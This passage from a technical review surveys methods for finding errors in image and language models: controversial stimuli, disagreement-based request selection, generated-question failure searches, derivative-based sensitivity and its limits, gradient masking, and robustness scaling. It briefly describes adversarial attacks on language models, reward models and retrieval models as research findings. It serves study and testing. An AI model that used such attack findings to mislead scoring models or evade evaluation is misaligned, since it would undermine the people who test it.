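| GPT-2 small and medium | 25 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.03 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 29.84 |
| Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B | 25 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 |

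Almost every text that one language model generated was less likely under the other. On 25-token texts from GPT-2 small, the difference in log-probability reached 3.95 nats per token, so GPT-2 small gave each token on average about 50 times the probability that GPT-2 medium did.

These results mostly describe the least likely texts in the range, so they do not show that the models disagree about most ordinary language. Every text counts equally, and most of the texts have scores near the upper limit. A 25-token text with a score of 4 has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, and one with a score of 3 has a probability of e⁻⁷⁵. If a model gives the same total probability to both kinds of text, there are e²⁵, or about 72 billion, times as many texts with a score of 4.

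Liu and colleagues also read some of the texts with the largest differences. GPT-2 medium gave low probabilities to texts that GPT-2 small had proposed about databases. GPT-2 small did the same with GPT-2 medium's texts about media decoders and PCIe, a standard for connecting computer parts. These examples may reflect systematic differences, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many texts concern each subject.

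To find out which model was right, annotators rated texts on which the scores differed by 0.6 to 1. Ratings ran from 0 (completely bad) to 1 (perfectly good), and the averages were about the same, at 0.56 for GPT-2 small's texts and 0.58 for GPT-2 medium's. Liu and colleagues still conclude that GPT-2 medium is better, because it also had a higher "recall" (0.57 compared with 0.32). But their recall is proportional to the number of good texts, and GPT-2 medium's was higher mainly because more of its texts had score differences of 0.6 to 1.

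A comparison between GPT-2 small and a copy with slight random noise in its weights gave a different pattern. Almost all the texts that the copy proposed were more likely under the original. Liu and colleagues suggest that this pattern could help detect copied models.

### Controversial sentence pairs, judged by people

*Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) adapted controversial stimuli from images to sentences. One hundred native English speakers each completed 165 trials, in which they saw a pair of eight-word sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in speech or writing.

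The experiment compared nine models. Two use the frequencies of two-word and three-word sequences (2-gram and 3-gram), two are recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM), and five are transformers (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM, ELECTRA and GPT-2). On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, all nine models predicted people's choices about equally well, and even the 2-gram model did quite well.

Golan and colleagues then searched collections of real sentences for pairs on which two models disagreed. Now the models differed clearly, with GPT-2 and RoBERTa doing best and the 2-gram model worst. GPT-2 still made mistakes, such as giving a higher probability to "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" than to "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". ELECTRA and all ten people who saw that pair chose the sentence about rust.

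To find stronger disagreements, they altered sentences. Starting from a real sentence n, the search looks for a sentence s that solves

minimise log p_B(s), subject to log p_A(s) ≥ log p_A(n)

The altered sentence thus becomes as unlikely as possible under B while staying at least as likely as the original under A. The search picks one of the eight positions and looks through 29,157 words for the best replacement, then moves to another position. It stops after eight failed attempts in a row. Wang and Simoncelli's method for images also changes one score while holding another fixed, but it follows a gradient instead of trying out words.

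For example, the search turned "Luke has a ton of experience with winning" into "Nothing has a world of excitement and joys", which GPT-2 rates as much less likely than the original but ELECTRA does not. With the two models' roles swapped, the search produced "Diddy has a wealth of experience with grappling".

When people chose between two altered sentences, GPT-2, RoBERTa and ELECTRA predicted their choices best, while the RNN and the two frequency models predicted far fewer than half of them correctly. As with images, these scores can be used to rank the models, but they don't measure how often each is wrong in general. In one error, GPT-2 rated "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" about 40 billion times as likely as "You can reach his stories on an instant", although all ten people preferred the second sentence.

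Other trials paired an altered sentence with its original. Model A rates the altered sentence at least as likely as the original, so people who agreed with its ratings would choose the altered sentence at least half the time. But people systematically preferred the original, whichever of the nine models was model A. In 67.6 percent of these trials, at least nine of ten people made the same choice, compared with about 2 percent by chance. (The paper gives 1.1 percent, which counts agreement on only one of the two sentences.) The altered sentences therefore show clear errors in every model, including the best one.

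Golan and colleagues also compared two ways of calculating a sentence's probability in models such as BERT, which do not read from left to right. An older method did slightly better than their own on random pairs of sentences. On sentences made so that the two methods would disagree, their method was markedly closer to the choices of 30 new participants.

The models had different training data, so the experiment can't show whether architecture or data explains the ranking. It also doesn't sort the misjudged sentences by type of error, and without that, none of the failures can be called systematic.

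### Disagreement among newer models

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, selected requests by how much the answers of twelve commercial models, including Claude 4 Opus, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, disagreed. Language models wrote more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph with no caveats promising that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the standard deviation of these ratings to measure disagreement. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 requests.

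Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. Three language models judged by majority vote whether an answer was acceptable or a problem, meaning that it broke the rules or was ambiguous.

| Sample of 1,000 requests | At least one of the five answers a problem | All five answers a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
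| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Very different answers are unlikely to all follow the same rules, so the increase in the middle column is expected. The last column is more informative because it shows that selecting for disagreement also found more requests on which all five models failed. Zhang and colleagues trace many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the rules. However, any two judges agreed only about 70 percent of the time, and unlike with the sentence pairs, people did not settle the disputes.

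Texts on which language models differ may become harder to find. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the sentences that models and human readers select from texts. On its scale of agreement, two readers score 0.040, two models from 2024 score 0.056 and two from 2026 score 0.178. A model does not make an error by selecting a different sentence than a reader does, since readers also differ from each other. But if the models' errors are converging in the same way, a search for disagreement will miss more of them.

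Two other methods try to describe the differences they find. *BehaviorBox* (2025) groups words in context that one model predicts better than another, and labels each group. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) gives two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A third model lists the differences between their answers, then a program groups similar differences and has each group summarised. Real prompts show differences that users will meet, but rare differences are easy to miss. A difference that arises once in 10,000 prompts has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of 1,000.

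### ProbeLLM: searching with generated questions

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's answers with known correct ones, so it can also find errors that all models share. Its search does not need derivatives or a second model that disagrees with the first.

It starts from questions in five existing benchmarks that the tested model got wrong. A language model, in the main experiments GPT-5.2, writes new questions and uses web search and Python to work out the answers. It either moves to a new topic or varies an earlier question. To choose which question v to develop next, among those that grew out of question u, the search computes

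score(v) = E(v)/N(v) + β √(log N(u) / N(v))

N is the number of new questions written from a given question, and E is the number of those that the tested model got wrong. The first term raises the scores of questions that have led to many errors, and the second raises the scores of questions that the search has hardly explored. With β = 1 and N(u) = 12, a question with E = 7 and N = 10 scores 1.20, and one with E = 1 and N = 2 scores 1.61, so the next new question is written from the second.

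A program then groups failures with similar questions and errors, and a language model describes what each group has in common. The language model's input also includes similar questions that the tested model answered correctly, so that the description does not become too broad.

Huang and colleagues tested twelve models with 500 questions each. Error rates ranged from 31 to 90 percent, depending on the model and the benchmark. The search looks for failures, so these are not ordinary error rates. It found 10 groups of failures in DeepSeek V3.2 and 19 in Llama 3.1 8B, while each model's failures on the original benchmarks formed 4 groups.

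One group of failures involves arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, where an error in one step carries into later steps and the model's own check contradicts its calculation. In another, the model designs a database with a separate table for authors but also stores the author's name in the books table, so a name change has to be made in two places. These failures are systematic because one can say which questions cause them. But for the five models with published figures, 32 to 51 percent of the failures did not fit into any group.

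Five people checked samples of the results. When they saw four failures from one group and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93.3 percent of the time. They judged 93.6 percent of the reference answers correct. Wrong reference answers matter more for strong models. The search found an error rate of 75 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, and 29 percent for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. If 6.4 percent of the reference answers are wrong and GPT-5.2 answers those questions correctly, about a fifth of its apparent errors are actually correct answers.

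The number of groups of failures also depends on which model writes the questions. In the comparison of model versions, GPT-5.2 had 5 groups, but 10 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Llama 3.3 70B wrote the questions.

### A visible change without a threshold

Choosing inputs on which models disagree also works for text, with almost no changes. Two language models can score the same sentence even if their embeddings differ, and people can judge which model is right.

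Detection thresholds do not carry over to text as easily. Berardino and his co-authors could weaken a distortion until people no longer saw it, but a word replacement cannot be weakened this way, and any reader who compares the two sentences can see the change. It is more useful to ask whether people accept the new sentence, or whether it still means the same thing.

An experimenter could replace one word of a sentence, then two, and record when people begin to reject it. An eight-word sentence allows only eight steps, and they are unequal, since adding "not" can change the meaning more than replacing five words with synonyms. The experimenter could also start from paraphrases like those in *Fisher-IRG*. If people rated how much each variant changes the meaning, the experimenter could test whether a model's predictions change most for the variants with the highest ratings.

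## Whether local findings hold for larger changes and larger systems

Eigen-distortions and principal distortions describe how a network responds to extremely small changes around one image, and researchers have mostly computed them for networks that are small by current standards. To predict how a large system fails in use, researchers must generalise from tiny changes to visible ones, from one input to many, from one network to others of its kind, and from small networks to large systems. A finding can generalise in one of these ways but not another, so each needs separate evidence.

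### From tiny changes to visible ones

Derivatives can rank two models wrongly once the change is large. Take two models with one input value and one output:

f(x) = x + 0.5 sin(20x)

g(x) = 2x

At x = 0, f has a slope of 11 and g a slope of 2, so f is 5.5 times as sensitive. The table shows how much each output changes as x increases from zero.

| Step | Change in f predicted from its slope | Actual change in f | Actual change in g |
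|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 1.0 |

After a step of 0.5, g has moved more than four times as far as f. At smaller steps, f has moved farther up to about 0.14 and again between about 0.35 and 0.42, and g has moved farther everywhere else.

Feather and colleagues acknowledge that their sensitivity estimates are certain to hold only infinitesimally close to the base image, and that a strongly nonlinear model may behave differently a short distance away.

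Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026), in *How Local Is Local Enough?*, measured how short that distance is. They tested seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a representation. Among them were ResNet-50, a CLIP model and DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels. For each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs they added distortions of 17 sizes and compared the movement of the representation with the Jacobian's prediction. For distortions of size η in directions u, they computed

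r = average of ‖f(s + ηu) − f(s)‖² / average of ‖ηJu‖²

where both averages run over the directions. If r is 1, the predicted size of the movement is right. They also measured the angle between the actual and the predicted movement. The linear range ends at the smallest size where r is off by more than about 10 percent or the average cosine of the angle falls below 0.9.

A distortion of one gray level changes a typical pixel value by one brightness step. In random directions, the median linear range, meaning the distortion size up to which the linear prediction holds, was between 0.05 gray levels for CLIP and 0.31 for DINOv2. Rounding pixel values to save an image changes them by about 0.29 gray levels. The prediction therefore usually fails before the distortion is large enough to remain after the image is saved, let alone to be visible.

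The range is even shorter in the most sensitive direction, which eigen-distortions use. Based on the Jacobian, a distortion in this direction should move the representation 130 to 220 times as far as a random one of the same size. In four of the seven encoders, however, the median range was at most 0.0066 gray levels, the smallest size tested. At 1.17 gray levels, r was between 0.0006 for CLIP and 0.032 for DINOv2, so the representation moved only 2 to 18 percent as far as predicted. Random distortions of that size moved it further than predicted. A distortion of that size in the most sensitive direction therefore moved CLIP's representation at most about five times as far as a random one.

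In the three encoders for which Szymkowiak and colleagues tested many directions, the representation moved less than derivatives predicted in the most sensitive directions and more than predicted in the less sensitive ones. Derivatives therefore exaggerate the differences between directions, and a distortion predicted to have little effect on a network may still affect it when large enough to see. Smooth distortions had the same problem, since their median linear range was also below half a gray level.

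Derivatives can still be useful for finding errors. DeepFool, an attack from 2016, treats a classifier as linear, moves the image just past the nearest predicted class boundary, and repeats this with new derivatives until the label changes. The first step would always change the label if the linear prediction were exact, but across four classifiers it did so for only 8.5 to 39.4 percent of the photographs. A few more steps were usually enough, and the final distortion was typically no more than 0.6 percent longer than the shortest label-changing distortion in the same direction.

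Szymkowiak and colleagues found something similar for ODIN, a method for detecting unusual images that changes each image slightly to raise the classifier's confidence. The derivative correctly predicted whether confidence would rise or fall for at least 97.8 percent of the images, but the typical change was only 31 to 64 percent as large as predicted.

The principal distortions of AlexNet and ResNet50 also changed labels mainly in the network that was relatively more sensitive to them, at sizes of up to about two-thirds of a gray level. Those sizes exceed the typical linear range, so the ranking of the two networks' sensitivities held at least slightly beyond that range. For the much larger distortions that people can see, an experimenter can run each model on the distorted image and compare the actual responses, which takes only one ordinary pass through the network per image. Berardino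 did this in his thesis when he compared the models' distances at the distortion sizes his observers had seen.

### Derivatives that hide a weakness

A model can also look insensitive because its derivatives are uninformative. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues found that several defences against adversarial examples caused this problem, which is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but an attack that follows the derivatives misses them.

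For example, suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the image reaches the network. Almost every tiny change disappears in the rounding, so the derivatives and the sensitivities calculated from them are all zero. Yet changing a pixel from 14 to 16 changes the value the network receives from 10 to 20. A defence can also transform each image at random, so the derivatives differ from one run to the next.

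The problem still occurred after 2018. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a newer defence whose classification error, plotted for slightly different versions of an image, formed a surface full of spikes, which trap a search that follows derivatives. Switching off the defence's random preprocessing made the surface much smoother, although a clear trap remained. Two existing tests would have revealed the masking.

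Adversarial training can make derivatives misleading. Szymkowiak and colleagues compared ResNet-50s trained against increasingly large distortions. With the strongest training, the squared movement of the representation under random distortions, as predicted from derivatives, was about 1,700 times smaller than without adversarial training. But the linear range stayed at 0.20 to 0.23 gray levels. At 37 gray levels, the squared movement was 658 times the prediction.

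At 37 gray levels, the strongly trained network's squared movement was about 39 percent (658/1,700) of what the derivatives predict for the ordinary network. The ordinary network probably moves less than predicted at that size, as the standard encoders did, so the true gap is probably less than threefold rather than 1,700-fold.

This means that the contrast between standard and adversarially trained networks in their principal distortions may not hold for large changes. It does not mean that adversarial training fails, since the training is supposed to protect against small distortions, and a network has to respond to large changes that alter what an image shows.

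One could instead train networks so that their derivatives can be trusted. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) proposed a training method for networks built from piecewise linear functions. It enlarges the region around an input in which the derivatives provably stay the same. An auditor who receives a finished network benefits only if the developer used this method.

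### From one input to many

Feather and colleagues computed distortions separately for 100 photographs and looked for a pattern in the results. Two methods from 2026 instead combine a network's sensitivities across many inputs, either before or after comparing it with another network.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average over images before comparing two networks. They choose k directions, compute JᵀJ in those directions for every image, and average the matrices to get one matrix G for each network. They add a small multiple of the identity matrix to each G so that no eigenvalue is zero. They then calculate the Fisher–Rao distance δ between the two networks' matrices and convert it into a similarity score of e^(−δ/√k). For any mix of distortions in the chosen directions, the networks' average squared sensitivities differ by at most a factor of e^δ.

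Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino use the two networks' matrices at each input to compute the distance 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), then average the distances over all inputs.

The order matters, as an example with three networks, two images and two input values shows.

| Network | JᵀJ at image 1 | JᵀJ at image 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | diag(9, 1) | diag(1, 9) | diag(5, 5) |
| Q | diag(5, 5) | diag(5, 5) | diag(5, 5) |
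| R | diag(10, 10) | diag(10, 10) | diag(10, 10) |

P and Q have the same average, so averaging first gives them a similarity of 1, even though they differ on both images. Comparing first gives a distance of 1 − √(1/9), or 0.67. For Q and R, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's distance is zero because it ignores overall scale, while the other method gives a similarity of 0.5.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani matched layers across ten small networks using 1,024 images, and tested whether it was better to compare layers before or after averaging over the images. To isolate the effect of the order, they used the same kind of distance both ways. When comparing first, they applied it to each image separately and averaged the results. Comparing first did somewhat better with the 16 directions in which the images varied most, but with 128 directions it found the right layer only 56.9 percent of the time, against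 81.5 percent for averaging first.

Accuracy also depends on which directions are used. With 768 directions, averaging first was right 85.1 percent of the time when the directions were random and 93.8 percent when they were those in which the images varied most. Including more directions can also lower accuracy. In the recordings from mouse visual cortex, the animals saw striped patterns that varied in orientation, fineness and position. Leaving out orientation raised the accuracy of identifying the visual area from 45.8 to 50.0 percent.

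A difference between two groups of networks is more likely to be systematic if it appears along a distortion direction shared by all the images, but the effect is weaker. Distortions tailored to each image separate the groups at least as well, on average, as any single shared distortion.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino used their distance to compare networks on a task that requires remembering two angles during a delay. Some were recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves through a nonlinear function, and others were state-space models, whose memory evolves linearly within each block. The distance grouped the networks by architecture and separated trained from untrained ones. Under RSA, a trained recurrent network was no more similar to a trained state-space model than to an untrained one. Under a method that compares only the dynamics, untrained recurrent networks were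 the most similar to trained state-space models.

They also used the method on Stable Diffusion XL, a large image generator. They mixed the encodings of four prompts in proportions set by two numbers, and measured how the distribution of generated images responded to those numbers. The response changed systematically as they made the prompt steer the generator more strongly. The calculation was possible for a model this large only because they reduced the input to two dimensions, so it would miss a weakness in any other direction.

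Neither study searched for errors. Both methods also rely on the Jacobian at each input, so averaging over a million images would not make the results valid for larger distortions.

### From one network to others of its kind

The contrast between AlexNet and ResNet50 persisted after retraining from other random starting weights, and Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani provide further evidence that such differences are not due to chance in one training run. They split their networks ten times into a group for computing deformations and a group for testing them. Each time, the deformations separated the test networks better than all three kinds of control deformation.

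Several network designs also have a short linear range after training. Before training, the range was 0.26 gray levels for ResNet-50, 13.2 for ConvNeXt-T, a more modern convolutional network, and 6.9 for ViT-S, a small vision transformer. Szymkowiak and colleagues found that after training on ImageNet, the ranges were 0.15, 0.12 and 0.16, respectively. They also trained networks with 8 to 218 layers on CIFAR-10. Before training, the range shrank in proportion to the number of layers, but after training it was nearly the same at every depth.

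Theory suggests that the worst case is less reassuring. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) studies the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. This constant can explode in deep networks that normalise their activity between layers. The result is consistent with the measurements, which describe typical photographs rather than the worst possible input. But it means that the worst distortion for a shallow network may not indicate how bad the worst distortion for a deep one can be.

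### From small networks to large ones

Experiments on very small networks take little compute, but only some of their results hold for larger networks. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports a similar test of the linear approximation in small networks trained on handwritten digits. After training, the approximation held for distortions up to length 0.4 in the most sensitive directions and 1.2 in the least sensitive ones. The larger image encoders also had the shortest range in their most sensitive direction. Before training, the range in the small networks was only 0.2 to 0.4 in all directions. Training therefore lengthened the range in these networks, but shortened it in the three ImageNet networks. The test on digits considered only the angle of the movement, not its size, which may explain part of the disagreement.

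Even the ImageNet study mainly covers encoders with fewer than about 100 million parameters. Szymkowiak and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of models have a similarly short linear range.

For larger models, most of the evidence concerns error rates under visible distortions. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The tests used geometric patterns laid over the photograph, blur and other corruptions, inserted objects, and artistic renderings. The study measured how many of the images each model had classified correctly were misclassified after the change.

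On average, this failure rate was 13.4 percentage points lower for a model ten times as large, and 3.2 points lower for one with ten times as much training data. The largest training set was about 18,000 times the size of the smallest. By this trend, that difference corresponds to a drop of about 13 points, about the same as for a tenfold increase in model size. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so part of the apparent effect of data may come from size.

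The choice of training images also seems to matter. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest failure rate, 10.3 percent. SigLIP models came close but did not match it, although they were trained on about 155 times as many images, chosen less selectively. The models also differ in training method, so the comparison does not prove that selection caused the difference.

In a ten-class test by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people stayed above 93 percent accuracy even under the strongest overlay of geometric patterns, while the accuracy of most models often dropped considerably under the weakest overlay. The researchers did not tailor the distortions to any model, so a large model may still have weaknesses of its own that this test misses.

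When an attacker does tailor the changes, size is a less reliable protection. Three studies of language and text models reach different conclusions:

- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) covers 21 language models that had to learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of which had been altered to mislead them. More capable models generally tolerated more alteration, although one with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than one with 7 billion. Models that did the task poorly without any alteration tolerated almost none.
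- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three reward models, which score the quality of answers, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Attacks that insert a sentence succeeded more often on the larger models, and the middle one was generally the most robust.
- *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) concerns models that search for documents by comparing representations. Their robustness to attacks improved predictably with size only after adversarial training.

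A falling error rate also doesn't show which errors disappeared. Suppose a small model makes 30 errors in 100 tests and a large one makes 10. Those 10 may be among the 30, or they may all be new. If they are all new, the distortions that exposed the small model's errors are useless for testing the large one. Comparing the most sensitive directions of small and large models would answer the question directly, but none of these studies does so.

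### The cost of the calculation

The search for principal distortions takes a lot of computation but is still feasible for large models. Each of the 2,500 rounds multiplies the Fisher matrix of every model by two distortions, so one photograph requires 5,000 products per model. Each product takes as long as a few ordinary passes through the network, because it requires calculating Jv and then multiplying the result by Jᵀ.

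For a language model with 70 billion parameters, an ordinary pass over a text of 1,000 tokens needs about 140 trillion operations, or two per parameter for each token. If a product requires as much computation as five passes, 5,000 products need about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would finish in about two and a half hours, and 100 texts would take it about ten days. Spreading the texts over many processors would shorten this. Memory is also an obstacle, since the parameters alone occupy 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, and multiplying by Jᵀ requires storing or recalculating the outputs of every layer.

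Measuring sensitivity in many directions for many inputs takes more computation. With 768 directions and 1,024 images, the method of Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani needs 786,432 Jacobian-vector products for each layer it compares. The directions span a quarter of the 3,072 input dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but only 0.5 percent of those of a 224 by 224 pixel colour image. For larger networks, Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani suggest using fewer images or directions and distributing the work over several machines.

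### Systems without usable derivatives

Limited access to models is a harder problem than the amount of computation. Many commercial models accept text or images over the internet and return only text, so an outside tester can't calculate Jv. If the model returns a probability, the tester can estimate its derivatives by changing one input value at a time, but this would take 150,529 queries for one 224-by-224-pixel colour image. Searches like the one through BigGAN avoid this problem because they don't need derivatives.

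Agents add further obstacles even for a developer with full access. An agent is a model that acts in several steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. The model chooses a command, which is discrete like all text, and reads the tool's result before choosing the next one. There is usually no derivative of a web page with respect to the search query. The agent may also store information and use it much later, so one different word early on can lead to a completely different sequence of actions. A linear approximation of the whole process would then be of little use.

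Two studies from August 2026 show what testers can do instead. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for failures of world models, which predict the result of an action and can help a robot plan. In their main test, a simulated robot pushes a block towards a goal. Their program varied the starting positions, all of which the simulator allows, and looked for those that caused the largest prediction errors. It combined a statistical estimate of where errors are likely with changes to one position at a time.

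With 64 attempts on a set of 12,016 starting conditions, the new program found an error above a fixed threshold in 54.7 percent of runs, compared with 40.6 percent for a standard search method and 10.9 percent for random search. The difference between the new program and the standard method could be due to chance.

Shi and colleagues then checked whether the failures were repeatable. When they reran selected conditions with new random seeds, the error score, an average over the worst runs, was 1.311, compared with 1.186 for the default starting condition. The failures recurred, but the gap was modest. The researchers also tested conditions that differed from each of the eight worst by a single step in one position. These neighbouring conditions had an average score of 1.252, compared with 0.608 around middling conditions and 0.546 around random ones, so the worst errors filled small regions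 of the input space.

The same check would suit calculated distortions, which may cause an error only with one precise pattern and size. However, the study is very indirect evidence about derivatives, because it did not calculate any and its starting conditions do not show how far a linear prediction would hold. It also does not estimate how often such conditions would occur in use.

In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a diagnosis made on one model holds for a later one. They gave agents based on Google's Gemini models a simulated security task that required finding a generated value, completing several other steps, and then using the value. The researchers had access to the models only through an online service, so they recorded which stages each agent completed.

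Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed before it found the value, apparently because it tried to log in to one service when the information was on another. To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues added a message identifying each service. In matched runs, they replaced it with an uninformative message of the same length. They then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same task and messages.

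| Model | Found the value with the uninformative message | Found the value with the helpful message | Finished the task after finding the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 95.4% | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98.9% | 79.1% | 36.1% |

The message that helped the older model hindered the newer one. The newer model almost always found the value without help but usually failed at a later stage. A tester who relied on the old diagnosis would have tried to correct a problem the newer model didn't have, and made its performance at that stage worse.

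The matched runs are good evidence that the message caused the difference within each model. They do not explain why its effect reversed, and they cover one task and two models from the same company. Still, the reversal shows that a weakness found in one model needs to be tested again on its successor. Because a message in plain language is very different from a small distortion of an image, this result does not show that a network's most sensitive directions change between generations.
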